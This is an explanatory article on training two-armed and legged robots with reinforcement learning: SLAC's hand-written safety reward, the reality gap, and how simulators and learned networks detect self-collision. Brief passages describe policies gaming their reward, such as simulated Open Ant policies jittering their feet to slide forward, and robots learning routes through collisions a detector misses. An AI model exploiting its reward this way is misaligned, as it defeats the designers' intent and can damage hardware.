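# Penalising self-collision and other unsafe states in simulation before a robot learns in the real world

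## How a robot can damage itself while it learns

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. A bad attempt in a computer game only wastes time, but a physical robot can damage itself. In the first minutes, before it has learned anything, it may drive an arm into its own body, lean on a table until something breaks, or fall over.

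One remedy is to let the robot make its worst mistakes in a simulator, where a program deducts points for every collision. The physical robot then uses only the behaviours that this training produced. In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) developed this approach for a two-armed wheeled robot that wipes whiteboards and clears rubbish off tables.

### Reinforcement learning on a robot

A robot's *state* at any moment covers the angles and speeds of its joints and the position of everything around it. The robot never senses the whole state. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, it gets a depth-camera picture, which software reduces to 50 points, and seven numbers from sensors in its body. An *action* is one set of motor commands, which in these experiments is 17 numbers: three for the speed of the base, two for the camera head, and six for each hand, to shift and turn it slightly. The robot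 carries out ten actions a second. After each one it receives a *reward*, a number that the designers have tied to the task. A *policy*, usually a neural network, turns the sensor readings into the next action.

Learning means changing the policy so that it collects more reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The quantity to maximise is the average, over many attempts, of the *discounted return*

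G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and γ (gamma) a discount factor, typically a little below 1. With γ = 0.99 and ten actions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value.

Many algorithms also train a second network to estimate the *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose an action swings the elbow towards the torso, and the designers penalise the collision that follows half a second later. An accurate Q-function gives that action a low value before the elbow hits the torso. But the network becomes accurate by learning from actual collisions, usually many of them.

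The robot also has to try actions whose value it cannot yet estimate, or it would never find better ones. This is called *exploration*, and early in training it is close to random. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm widely used in robotics, draws each action at random around the policy's current output. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, treat an untrained SAC policy as pure noise, and their training runs bypass the policy for the first 1,000 steps and use uniformly random actions instead. They also drove a simulated arm with noise alone for 50 steps. With the usual noise, which is independent from one step to the next, the gripper jittered, and its maximum distance from the starting point averaged 24.5 cm. With "red" noise, in which each step resembles the last, that distance was 61.4 cm, and the commands were 19 times less jerky.

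*Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which draws on experience with three real robots, lists motor damage and faster wear among the effects of jitter. Smoother noise reduces that problem, but it also moves the arm further, and López and Cruz warn that it can push a robot against the boundaries of its workspace. On a robot with two arms, the other arm and the torso lie inside that workspace, so smoothing probably does little to prevent self-collisions and might even make them more frequent.

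When a two-armed robot explores at random, the 17 numbers that move it are not coordinated with each other. One hand may move towards the chest while the other is already there and the base is turning towards a table. SLAC's first author, Jiaheng Hu, said in an AIhub interview, *How can robots acquire skills through interactions with the physical world?* (2026), that random exploration in the real world is "often very very dangerous" because the robot can break itself and never recover.

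### Self-collision and other unsafe states

*Self-collision* is contact between two parts of the same robot that are not meant to touch. For example, a robot reaching across its front for a sponge can hit its torso with its elbow or knock its forearms together. The number of ways this can happen grows quickly with the number of limbs. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025) lists 29 pairs of body parts to keep apart on one humanoid, including the left elbow and the torso, the two elbows, and the left shoulder and the right hand.

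An *unsafe state* is any condition of the robot or its surroundings that the designers have decided the robot should avoid. Self-collision is one example. Another is a hand pressing a sponge against a whiteboard so hard that the board or the wrist may give way. The definition depends on the job. In the whiteboard scene that Hu and colleagues simulated, the robot is supposed to touch the board, while in their table scene it loses reward for bumping into the table.

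Designers also have to decide how early to treat a robot's movement as dangerous. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) counts a robot's position and speed as safe from self-collision only if the robot could brake as hard as possible and stop without hitting itself. An arm moving fast towards the torso can therefore be in an unsafe state while it is still some distance away, whereas a rule that checks only for contact would not detect the danger until the arm hit the torso.

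Robots can still collide with themselves after training. *CoFreeVLA* (2026) tests six vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, on five two-handed tasks such as pouring beans and nesting cups. Without a safety layer, their average collision rate was 0.54. Adding a module that estimates the short-term risk of self-collision and can hold back a command reduced the rate to 0.23 and raised the success rate from 0.45 to 0.61. These models had already learned from data, unlike a policy that is still sending random commands.

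### Wear and breakage on record

The Open Ant is a small four-legged robot built for research on learning. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) modelled it on a popular simulated test problem so that researchers who know only simulation could try their algorithms on a real machine. The robot weighs 1.2 kg, has eight motors and 3D-printed legs, and can learn to walk from scratch in roughly an hour. Its parts cost about $2,200. Its reward is the distance it has covered in the desired direction since the last step, so damage lowers the reward only if it slows the robot down.

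The robot gradually wore holes in its own feet, and the team fitted it with "socks" of a rubbery plastic. A leg broke during a learning run, though a missing screw may have contributed. Earlier, during development, a hip cover had fractured and a leg housing had cracked. Fine dust from the fibreboard floor also built up and changed the grip of the feet. Lupu and colleagues cut the initial period of random actions from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly because those actions could harm the robot. It learned about as well as before.

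All of this is wear and breakage caused by impacts and load. The Open Ant's proportions and joint limits prevent it from hitting itself, and its motors are large for its size. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) took the same approach in *Physical Atari* with an even simpler machine that works the joystick of an old games console. All its movement runs through bearings to reduce wear, and it has learned non-stop for weeks without a mechanical failure.

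A robot that learns by trial and error can avoid damaging itself if its body gives it few ways to do so. This approach suits a robot that pushes a joystick better than a household robot. Two arms that share a workspace are useful because they can meet in front of the body, and joint limits tight enough to prevent all contact would also prevent much of the work. Lupu and colleagues expect that more complex robots could take substantially more effort.

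The objects that a robot handles are at risk too. In *Models Matter*, Voigt and Haddadin (2026) had 22 industrial-grade arms learn to insert plugs, keys and sockets into tight openings. They compared SAC with another common algorithm, PPO, under control schemes that built in more or less knowledge of the physics. In the most destructive setting that they ran on every task, the policy commanded forces directly, over a range scaled to the task. SAC damaged or destroyed 26 objects and PPO 31. Scaling the range raised the average success rate from 7.5 to 27 per cent, but it also increased the damage. At the next step up in the force-controlled series, the robots broke so many parts that the researchers did not run it on the full set of tasks.

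Their results also suggest that learning on hardware need not be destructive. A more structured method solved all 22 tasks, each in under an hour on the real arm and without a simulator, and caused no damage beyond normal wear. It makes the arm yield like a spring on contact, which limits the forces whatever actions the learning algorithm selects. However, someone has to tell the system where the goal is and break the job into phases such as approach, contact and insertion. That is feasible for inserting a plug, but much harder for a robot that should learn new household tasks on its own.

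### Training in simulation or on the robot

The longer a robot takes to learn, the more chances it has to damage itself. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) reports that most algorithms need millions of interactions. At ten actions a second, one million steps take about 28 hours of continuous motion. Hu and colleagues used ten million steps for the simulated part of their training, which would have taken the physical robot more than eleven days without a pause. Their real-world training took 30,000 steps, or 50 minutes.

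Researchers have shortened learning on hardware, mainly by starting from human demonstrations or earlier data. But *SEVI* (2026) points out that complex tasks can still require long sessions in which people watch the robot, reset the scene and step in, and that the robot can behave unsafely while it explores.

The opposite course is to do all the training in simulation and then copy the finished policy to the robot. A simulated robot can collide ten thousand times and nothing breaks. Simulators also run faster than real time, with many copies in parallel. The trouble comes at the transfer, because of the *reality gap*, the difference between how the simulator behaves and how the physical robot and its surroundings behave. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, define the part that concerns motion as

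G_dyn = E₍ₛ,ₐ₎ [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

D measures the mismatch between the simulator's prediction of what happens next (T_sim) and what does happen (T_real). The expression averages D over the states s and actions a that occur in the real world. A similar expression covers the difference between simulated and real sensor readings.

Simulators differ from real robots in many, mostly mundane ways. They usually treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid, while real ones bend and vibrate. Real motors respond late, and a draining battery weakens them. Friction and deformation at a point of contact are especially hard to compute, and few simulators model wear. *Physical AI* (2026) says these mismatches make the robot overshoot, slip unexpectedly or jam, and recommends replaying identical commands in the simulator and on the hardware to find the discrepancy. Small errors also compound,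 because one early mistake puts the robot in a situation its training did not cover, where its next action is likely to be worse.

In early simulated training of the Open Ant robot, some policies scored well by jittering the feet very fast, which slid the simulated robot forward but not the real one. After adjusting the simulator, Lupu and colleagues tried ten simulator-trained policies on the hardware. All ten made the robot walk in the right direction, so the simulator had modelled the essentials correctly, but the policy that ranked first in simulation ranked sixth on the real robot.

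A better simulator narrows the gap, but Hu told AIhub that building one accurate enough for a single task can take days or months. He added that some tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard, are hard to simulate because they involve liquids, cloth or constant contact.

Training in simulation is safe but depends on an accurate simulator, while training on the real robot needs no simulator but is slow and may break the robot. A *low-fidelity simulator* is a compromise. It reproduces rough shapes and possible contacts, but not appearance, friction, deformation or exact forces. Hu and colleagues built each of theirs in under 20 minutes. Their simulated whiteboard is a surface that the robot can touch, but it has no ink to wipe off, so the robot could not learn the whole wiping task in simulation.

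An imperfect simulator may still be good enough to teach a robot to avoid hitting its torso with its elbow. Whether two parts of a robot touch depends mainly on their shapes and the joint angles, and engineers already have the shapes from the robot's design. Simulators simplify those shapes to save computing time, so the match isn't perfect, and Aljalbout and colleagues name real self-collisions as one possible result. Even so, geometry is much easier to model accurately than the drag of a sponge on a board.

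In SLAC, the robot first practises a variety of behaviours in simulation without a set task, and is penalised for collisions, excessive force and violent commands. The network that produces these behaviours is then fixed, and a second network learns the real task on the physical robot by choosing among them. The robot still chooses more or less at random at first, but from practised movements instead of raw motor commands. Real-world training did produce a few safety violations, so Hu's description of the behaviours to AIhub as "always safe" is a slight overstatement.

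## The safety reward: four penalties and their weights

At every step of SLAC's simulated training, a program scores the robot's movement by adding two numbers. One is the *skill reward*, which is for behaviours that are distinct from one another and each control one part of the scene. The other is the *safety reward*, which is negative when the robot enters an unsafe state or moves in a way likely to lead to one. Hu and colleagues define it as

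r_safe = −0.01 ‖a‖² − 0.1 ‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2 · I_collision − 0.05 · I_force

where a is the robot's current action, a list of 17 numbers, and a_prev is the action a tenth of a second earlier. To compute ‖a‖², the program squares each of the 17 numbers and adds up the results. For ‖a − a_prev‖² it does the same with the differences between the two actions. I_collision is 1 if there is a collision at that step and 0 if there is none. I_force works the same way for excessive contact force. Every term subtracts something or is zero, so the best possible score is zero.

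The 2025 version of SLAC counts a force above 70 as excessive. The formula gives no unit, but if the unit is the newton, 70 is roughly the weight of a 7 kg object. The 2026 version keeps all four weights, but its formula gives no threshold, only the word "force".

### What each penalty prevents

The size penalty, 0.01 ‖a‖², discourages large commands, which mostly means high speeds. The camera head's two numbers set a position, so their penalty depends on where the camera points rather than how fast it turns. Doubling a command quadruples its penalty. Doubling a robot's speed also quadruples its kinetic energy and braking distance, so squaring the commands matches the physical danger fairly well.

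The change penalty, 0.1 ‖a − a_prev‖², discourages sudden starts, stops and reversals. Smooth movements put less strain on the motors, and they probably transfer better to the physical robot because they cause less of the vibration that simulators leave out.

The program calculates both of these penalties from the commands alone, without checking for contact. It therefore penalises a violent swing from the moment it begins, even with nothing nearby. The robot also gets feedback at every step, whereas collisions happen only occasionally. But the program can't tell from the commands where an arm is heading, so a hand moving slowly towards the chest incurs almost no penalty until it gets there.

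The collision penalty covers that case. It applies only at steps with a collision, but training the Q-function extends its deterrent effect to earlier movements that lead to collisions.

The force penalty matters most when the robot is supposed to touch something. In the whiteboard scene, the robot practises touching the board and varying how hard it presses. Touching the board presumably does not count as a collision, so only the force penalty directly discourages pressing too hard.

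### A hand-written reward and learned behaviour

Hu and colleagues wrote the formula for the safety reward and set its four weights before training, and nothing that happens in the simulator changes them. Calling the reward "learned" would therefore be imprecise, because that term describes, for example, a network trained on human judgements of which movements look dangerous.

The robot learns behaviour that scores well under the formula. The learning takes place in the *decoder*, the network that turns a chosen behaviour and the current sensor readings into motor commands. Its inputs include the robot's distance and angle to the board or table, and the robot's previous action, which lets the decoder account for how large a change each new command would be.

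In each training cycle, the decoder moves the simulated robot and the program stores the steps. The program then draws a random batch of 1,024 stored steps, calculates the reward for each, and uses the results to improve a second network, which estimates the Q-function. Finally, it adjusts the decoder towards actions with higher estimated Q-values.

In the general method, the skill reward depends on learned networks that predict, from the state of the scene, which behaviour the robot is carrying out. To constrain what the robot would learn in their robot experiments, Hu and colleagues instead designed the skill reward by hand, as they had the safety reward.

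The decoder is fixed before it is used on the physical robot, so the safety reward cannot correct it there. If a dangerous movement was not penalised in simulation, the decoder may still produce it. The reward for the real task also penalises collisions and large forces, but it can only influence which of the decoder's behaviours the robot uses.

### What the prices encourage

An example shows how the weights compare, assuming that the program scales each of the 17 numbers to lie between −1 and 1, as is common with soft actor-critic. Suppose all 17 are at 0.5, so that the whole robot is moving at a moderate pace. Their squares add up to 17 × 0.25 = 4.25, and the size penalty is 0.0425 per step. If all 17 then flip from 0.5 to −0.5 in one step, each changes by 1, and the change penalty is 0.1 × 17 = 1.7, more than eight times the penalty for one step of collision.

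| Event | Penalty counted | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still without contact | All four | 0 |
| All 17 numbers at 0.5, one step | Size | 0.0425 |
| All 17 numbers drop from 0.5 to 0 in one step | Change | 0.425 |
| All 17 numbers go from −0.5 to 0.5 in one step | Change | 1.7 |
| The same reversal spread evenly over ten steps | Change | 0.17 |
| One step of collision | Collision | 0.2 |
| Fifty steps of collision | Collision | 10 |
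| Fifty steps of collision with excessive force | Collision and force | 12.5 |
| Fifty steps of random commands | Size and change | about 60 |

Each of the robot's learned behaviours, which Hu and colleagues call *latent actions*, lasts 50 steps, or five seconds. If the robot is in collision for an entire latent action, the penalties total 10 without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, they would total about 7.9 when valued from the first step.

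Random commands incur by far the largest penalties. If the program draws each number at random between −1 and 1, the two movement penalties average about 1.19 per step, or six times the collision penalty. An untrained robot therefore gains more at first from making its commands smaller and smoother than from avoiding contact, and it will probably learn to do so first. Smoother movement alone might not prevent self-collisions, since smooth random motion carries an arm further than jitter does. The size penalty limits this by keeping commands small, but only the collision penalty treats a swing towards the torso differently from a swing away from it.

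The penalties also favour braking early over stopping the whole body at the last moment. Suppose the whole robot is moving at 0.5 and an elbow is about to hit the torso. Stopping everything in one step incurs a penalty of 0.425, more than two steps of contact would. If the elbow would only have touched the torso for a tenth of a second, the emergency stop is penalised more than the contact. Slowing down evenly over five steps incurs a total of 0.085 in change penalties, less than half the penalty for that brief contact. If only one hand is moving, bringing its six numbers to zero at once incurs 0.15, which is still less than the penalty for one step of collision.

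The formula's weakest point is probably how it handles severity. I_collision has only two values, so a scratch and a crash get the same collision penalty, and excessive force adds just 0.05. A single hard blow that lasts one step gets a total penalty of 0.25, while five seconds of light touching gets 10, or 40 times as much. On real hardware the blow is more likely to break something. The formula does penalise hard blows indirectly, since they usually require fast movement, which has its own penalty. Designers can also make a collision penalty vary with distance or depth of contact, which gives the robot more information than a two-valued penalty.

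The penalty for a brief tap is also small in absolute terms. At 0.2, it is about the same as the penalty for half a second of moderate movement with the whole body. Whether that is enough to deter the robot depends on the skill reward, which has to be large enough to make moving worthwhile, because under the safety reward alone the robot would do best by standing still forever.

For the same reason, a large enough skill reward can outweigh the penalty for a collision under this formula. Hu and colleagues introduce the four penalties as "universal safety constraints", but a strict constraint would rule out a collision however much reward it brought. Hu's description in the AIhub interview is more accurate: the training objective "encourages" safe behaviour.

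All these figures depend on the assumed scale. If the hand commands were in metres, a shift of 5 cm would enter the formula as 0.05, and its penalty would be 100 times smaller than that of a command of 0.5. The penalty for a collision would then be large compared with the penalty for movement. The penalties for collision and excessive force would stay the same, because they do not depend on the size of the commands.

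### One term for every collision

The formula has a single collision term, with no separate term for self-collision. The list of penalties in the main text of the 2025 version also refers only to "collisions". That wording could include an elbow hitting the torso, but it does not specify which contacts the program counts.

The trained robot's behaviour suggests that self-collision is among the penalised contacts. On their project page, Hu and colleagues show videos of the robot carrying out latent actions drawn from the learned set, and write that it "never collides with itself or the environment". This is weaker evidence than a count of collisions over thousands of simulated steps, because a robot that moves slowly and smoothly might avoid hitting itself in a few short videos without a specific penalty. The simulation code, which Hu links to from his homepage, should show the exact list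 of contacts.

If the term does cover both kinds of contact, the robot gets the same penalty for hitting its own torso as for bumping the table. A designer who considers self-collision worse cannot raise its penalty without also raising the one for hitting the table. And because I_collision is never more than 1, a robot that is already leaning on the table gets no extra penalty for hitting itself. Separate terms would avoid both problems but add another weight to choose.

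A single term does have a practical advantage, because the designer can change the list of forbidden contacts between scenes without altering the formula. The same 0.2 can then be used for both the whiteboard and the table.

### How universal the reward is

Hu and colleagues call the safety reward universal because they used the same terms and weights for every environment and task. They add that it could in principle take any form. In the 2026 version, they explain the choice by saying that the reward "generally encourages safe and robust robot behaviors".

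The formula contains nothing about whiteboards, sponges or rubbish. It needed no adjustment between the two scenes, even though one requires contact with the furniture and the other forbids it. This is a meaningful test of the reward, since contact is the difference that matters most here. A designer who can reuse the reward doesn't have to rebalance the penalties for each new scene.

Still, the test was small. The physical robot learned four tasks, but the safety reward was used only twice in simulation, both times with the same robot, because the decoder trains without any task and each pair of tasks shares one set of latent actions. The reward also depended partly on the scene. In the 2025 version, Hu and colleagues rewarded the robot for staying close to the board or table, which sped up training. This extra reward draws the robot towards objects it might hit, so the collision and force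 penalties matter more.

It is also unclear how much each penalty contributes. In the 2025 version, Hu and colleagues changed three parts of the method one at a time and measured how much more slowly the robot learned. They kept the safety reward throughout, so these comparisons do not show, for example, whether the robot would have been less safe without the change penalty or with twice the collision penalty.

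The weights and force threshold will probably need adjusting for a different robot. The threshold of 70 newtons is nearly six times the Open Ant's weight, but an industrial arm might exceed it in normal work. The movement penalties are added up over all the commands and the collision penalty is not, so movement counts for more relative to collision when a robot has more commands. Reversing all eight of the Open Ant's motors from −0.5 to 0.5 would add a penalty of 0.8, equal to four steps of collision. The 2026 version includes a simulated group of ten drones with 50 commands in total, and at the same weights the same reversal would add a penalty of 5, equal to 25 steps of collision. A designer could correct for this by averaging the movement penalties over the commands. The right force threshold would still depend on how much the robot, and whatever it touches, can withstand.

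## How a simulator detects self-collision, and how the detection can be learned

To apply a collision penalty like SLAC's, a program has to work out at every simulated step whether any two parts of the robot are touching. It calculates this from the robot's joint angles and the shapes of its parts.

### From joint angles to contact

Engineers divide a robot into *links*, the rigid parts between its joints. *Forward kinematics* is the calculation that turns the joint angles into the position and orientation of every link. It works outwards from the base: the shoulder angle determines where the elbow is, and the shoulder and elbow angles together determine where the wrist is. For the link after joint k, the calculation is

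T_k = A₁(q₁) · A₂(q₂) · … · A_k(q_k)

where q₁ to q_k are the joint angles on the way from the base to that link. Each A is a matrix that combines the rotation at one joint with the fixed dimensions of the robot there. The product, T_k, gives the link's position and orientation.

The program then puts a simplified shape around each link. Spheres are the easiest to check, because two spheres overlap when their centres are closer than the sum of their radii. A capsule, which is a cylinder with rounded ends, fits a forearm better. For two capsules, the program finds the shortest distance between their centre lines and subtracts both radii. A mesh, which is a surface made of many small triangles, follows the real outline most closely but takes the longest to check.

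Suppose that, seen from above, the torso is a circle with a radius of 15 cm and the hand is a circle with a radius of 5 cm. The shoulder is 25 cm to the right of the torso's centre. The upper arm is 30 cm long and points straight ahead, and the forearm is 25 cm long. If the elbow bends inwards by 90 degrees, the hand's centre is 30 cm in front of the torso's centre, and subtracting the two radii leaves a gap of 10 cm. If the elbow bends by 120 degrees, the centres are only 17.8 cm apart, so the gap is −2.2 cm, which means the hand and torso overlap.

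A sphere or capsule that covers a whole link usually sticks out beyond it, so the program reports some contacts too early and rules out poses that the robot could use. Gao, Yao and colleagues (2023) note in *Enhancing Dexterity in Confined Spaces* that two well-known planning methods that model the robot as spheres can hardly find a path through clutter.

The program also needs a list of which links to compare. A robot with n links has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of links. Gao and colleagues worked with a four-fingered robot hand whose model has 22 parts, or 231 pairs. They grouped the parts into four fingers and a palm, which left ten distances to track.

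Designers leave neighbouring links off the list of pairs to check for collisions. For example, the upper arm and forearm meet at the elbow, so their shapes always touch or overlap, and the program would report a collision at every step. Joint limits have to stop the elbow from folding too far instead. Designers can also drop pairs that can never touch, such as the head and a wheel.

For each remaining pair, the program can calculate a distance, which is negative if the shapes overlap. A physics simulator also calculates the force that pushes touching links apart. A penalty can use the distance, the force, or just whether the links are touching.

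### What the robot misses when checks are skipped

Checking for collisions takes time. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a standard geometry program called the Flexible Collision Library (FCL) needed 11 milliseconds to check one pose of the hand for collision with itself and with one outside point. A million poses took about 20 minutes with the work split over 20 processes. At that rate, checking the ten million steps of SLAC's simulated training would take more than three hours. Simpler shapes are faster to check, but designers who want to run thousands of robots in parallel still have a reason to check fewer pairs, use coarser shapes or switch self-collision off.

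With self-collision switched off, the simulated limbs pass through each other. The simulator calculates no force between them, and a contact penalty never applies. A robot rewarded for reaching a sponge on its other side may learn to move its hand straight through its chest. The physical robot would hit itself the first time it tried this.

In *STORM*, Bhardwaj, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2021) tested a controller that predicts the outcome of many candidate movements and favours those with the lowest cost. They gave a simulated robot arm five targets that it could reach only by colliding with itself. The arm spent 2,730 time steps in collision when self-collision had no cost, but none when the cost was added, and it then stopped short of the targets. A different controller that ignored self-collision repeatedly drove the arm into itself when the hand had to turn a long way. Neither controller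 learns by trial and error, but a policy trained without a self-collision check would also lack information about when the arm hits itself.

The program can also miss a collision if it checks too rarely. If it checks only once per action, at ten actions a second, a hand moving at one metre per second travels 10 cm between checks, which is far enough to pass through the other wrist undetected. Physics simulators usually reduce this risk by dividing each action into many smaller steps.

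In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to fall with less damage, first with simplified collision shapes and then with full models. The rate of contact with protected parts such as the head and hands fell from 43 per cent after the first stage to 0.7 per cent after the second. The change of shapes was probably not the only reason, because the second stage also started from more realistic falls and added training.

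### Flags, counts and forces

SLAC's collision term is a yes/no flag, which is easy to compute but gives no warning before contact.

A designer can instead count the links whose contact force exceeds a small threshold, such as 0.1 newtons. A robot that lands on an elbow, a hip and a knee is then penalised three times as much as one that bumps only an elbow. But simulators often report only the total contact force on each link, which doesn't show whether the elbow hit the torso or a table. A self-collision can also count twice, because the torso receives the same force as the elbow. Above the threshold, a light touch adds as much to the count as a hard blow.

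Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *PPL*, used a penalty that grows with force. They trained a four-legged robot to walk through low tunnels without cameras, so it had to notice the ceiling by bumping into it. For the head, the body and the hips, the penalty has the form

λ (1 − e^(−μf)) + I_contact

where f is the horizontal part of the contact force and I_contact is 1 during contact and 0 otherwise. The force part levels off at λ, and μ sets how quickly it gets there. When μf is 1, the force part is at 63 per cent of its maximum, and when μf is 3, it is at 95 per cent. The penalty therefore separates a light brush from a firm push, but hardly separates a hard blow from a very hard one. Ma and colleagues left out vertical force because horizontal force is what stops the robot from moving forward. For self-collision, a designer would want the whole force, since an elbow can hit the torso from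 any direction.

For the legs, Ma and colleagues used only yes/no flags. The robot can usually free a leg that bumps into something by moving just that leg, which it learns easily, but ducking under a ceiling requires moving all twelve joints at once. In the researchers' experience, the robot struggled to learn this from flags alone, because the penalties were too rare to show which way to move so many joints. Folding two arms past each other requires similar coordination, so a graded penalty might help there too.

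### A penalty that starts before contact

A penalty based on distance can start before contact, while flags, counts and forces stay at zero until something touches. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) tested such a penalty on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to reach a target past two upright pillars. The pillars had a radius of 3 cm in training and drifted by up to 1.5 cm from their usual positions. In the main experiments, the policy received information about the pillars only through the reward.

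Hao's basic reward favoured getting close to the target quickly. It deducted 0.2 for each step inside a pillar and 0.05 for every step of any kind. The version under test also deducted, for each pillar,

1.5 · ((8 − d) / 8)²

whenever the gap d between the gripper and the pillar was under 8 cm. This deduction is 0.375 at a gap of 4 cm and 1.5 at the surface, and it stays at 1.5 inside the pillar. Engineers call a function like this an *artificial potential field*, because it acts like a hill around each obstacle.

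Hao trained the policy 30 times with the distance penalty and 30 times without it. Each policy then tried to reach 50 targets, first with the original pillars and then with thicker ones. Hao also trained the policy without the distance penalty ten times with the collision penalty raised to 5 and ten times with it raised to 10. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of attempts that reached the target without touching a pillar.

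| Reward in training | Smallest gap at 3 cm radius | 3 cm radius | 4 cm radius | 5.5 cm radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5 | 32.9 | 9.5 |
| Collision penalty 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8 | 24.4 | 8.8 |
| Collision penalty 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2 | 55.6 | 18.0 |
| Collision penalty 0.2 and distance penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3 | 94.3 | 89.4 |

The distance penalty made no significant difference to success with the original pillars, but it helped when the pillars were thicker than in training. A policy that had learned to pass within a centimetre of the surface hit the thicker pillars, while one that had kept almost 5 cm away still had room to pass.

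Raising the collision penalty 25-fold barely widened the gap. Raising it 50-fold helped in some runs, but only two of the ten policies still succeeded at least half the time with the thickest pillars, compared with all 30 trained with the distance penalty. This makes sense because a collision penalty of any size is the same at a gap of 1 mm as at 10 cm. Since every step reduces the reward, the best policy takes the shortest path, which passes very close to the pillar. The distance penalty also eliminated collisions sooner. The median training run was free of them by 15,000 steps with the distance penalty, compared with about 127,500 without it.

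The wider clearance made the path about 19 per cent longer. Some targets at the far edge of the area also became harder to reach, and Hao did not establish why. Doubling the weight of the distance penalty stopped three of ten policies from learning to reach the target.

Hao gave the pillars no solid body, so the gripper could pass through them, at a penalty of 0.2 per step, and still reach the target. In early trials, hitting a pillar ended the attempt, and the policy without the distance penalty ended up colliding in every attempt during training. Under that rule, a comparison would have shown only that this policy had failed to learn.

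This choice made the penalty for a collision small compared with the reward for reaching the target. At full speed the gripper moves about 5 cm per step, so it can cross a 6 cm pillar in one or two steps and lose at most 0.4, while reaching the target earns a bonus of 5. Hao acknowledges that this partly explains the steep drop in success without the distance penalty. The runs with larger collision penalties are therefore a better test of the distance penalty, and it still clearly helps in those runs.

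The study concerns obstacles, but its main lesson probably applies to self-collision too. SLAC's collision term is also the same at every distance short of contact, and its penalty on large commands may favour short paths. A robot could therefore learn to swing its forearm past its torso with almost no gap. Unlike Hao's pillars, the torso won't be larger in reality than in simulation, but the real robot may have cables or covers that the model lacks, its links bend, and its joint sensors are slightly off. A gap of a few centimetres would keep these errors from causing a collision.

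A robot senses its own joint angles, so in principle it can work out how close its arms are to each other. Hao's results suggest that this information alone would not make it keep them apart. In a further test, the policy received the position and size of the pillars, but without the distance penalty it still collided in 58 per cent of attempts when the radius was 4 cm.

The details would need to change for self-collision. Hao checked only the gripper's position, but self-collision often involves elbows and forearms. An 8 cm margin around every link would also penalise two hands for working on the same object, so a designer could use a wide margin between elbow and torso and a very narrow one between the hands.

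### Training a network to detect self-collision

A distance penalty needs a distance for every pair of links at every step, so computation time matters more. One solution is to train a network to estimate the distance directly from the joint angles. Whether a robot touches itself depends only on its joint angles and its shape, so one trained network is enough until the shape changes, for example when someone fits a larger gripper.

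A program first draws random joint angles within the robot's limits. A geometric checker then labels each pose as free or colliding, or calculates the distance between the robot's parts. A neural network learns to predict the label or distance from the angles, and researchers test it on unseen poses. If collisions are rare among the random poses, a network can score well by predicting "free" every time. Gao and colleagues avoided this by making half of their two million samples collisions. Generating the samples took three hours, but the trained network could then check a million poses in 0.4 seconds on a graphics processor.

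Bhardwaj and colleagues' controller uses a network of this kind. With 500 candidate movements of 30 steps each, it has to check 15,000 poses before every command, and it sends about a hundred commands a second. The network takes the sine and cosine of each joint angle and predicts the distance between the two closest links. In this system the distance is positive when links overlap, and the cost is

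max(0, predicted distance)

so it is zero for a free pose and grows with the depth of the overlap. On average the network was more than 40 times faster than forward kinematics followed by a distance calculation. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not report how often it was wrong.

This cost is graded, but only after contact. A designer could make it start earlier by adding a margin to the predicted distance. With a 2 cm margin, for example, the cost would begin when the links were still 2 cm apart.

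Learned detectors can also help train another network to avoid collisions. *Robotic Telekinesis* (Sivakumar, Shaw and Pathak, 2022) presents a system that lets a person control a robot hand by moving their own hand in front of a camera. A network translates the person's hand pose into 16 joint angles for the robot. Because the two hands differ in shape, closely copying the person's pose sometimes makes the robot's fingers hit each other or the palm.

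A geometric checker could flag these poses, but its answer does not show the network how to correct them. A small change to a joint angle usually leaves the answer at "collision", so there is no slope to follow. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the checker's answer as a score that changes smoothly with the joint angles. Calculus then gives the *gradient*, which shows how the score would change if each joint moved slightly. If w stands for the settings of the translating network, q for the joint angles and c for the collision score, the chain rule gives

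∂c/∂w = (∂c/∂q) · (∂q/∂w)

The training program uses this to adjust the translating network so that the score falls. The collision network itself stays fixed throughout.

Sivakumar and colleagues tested six weights for the collision score on 3,000 human hand poses. Higher weights reduced self-collisions but made the imitation less faithful, and they found that a middle setting worked well in practice.

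Reinforcement learning does not need a detector with a gradient, so SLAC's program only has to put a number into the reward. A learned detector would mainly help a method like SLAC by estimating distance with little computation. It would still evaluate only one pose at a time, unlike a safety critic, which predicts future danger.

A program can also combine separate detectors for the robot's own body and for obstacles. Wullt, Mattsson and colleagues (2025), in *A neural signed configuration distance function for path planning of picking manipulators*, trained one network for each and used the smaller of the two distances. They measured distance as the change in joint angles needed to reach a collision. A penalty could instead use the two distances separately, giving self-collision its own term, which SLAC's formula lacks.

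### Missed collisions and false alarms

A learned detector sometimes raises a false alarm, so the robot avoids a harmless pose and loses some of its reach. It can also miss a collision, in which case the robot gets no penalty for hitting itself and may repeat the movement on real hardware.

Training can make a detector miss collisions more often than it did in testing. Researchers usually measure the error rate on random poses, but a robot soon stops choosing poses at random as it learns. If the quickest way to a reward leads through a collision that the detector misses, the robot will tend to learn that route. False alarms do not become more common in this way, because the robot learns to avoid the poses that trigger them.

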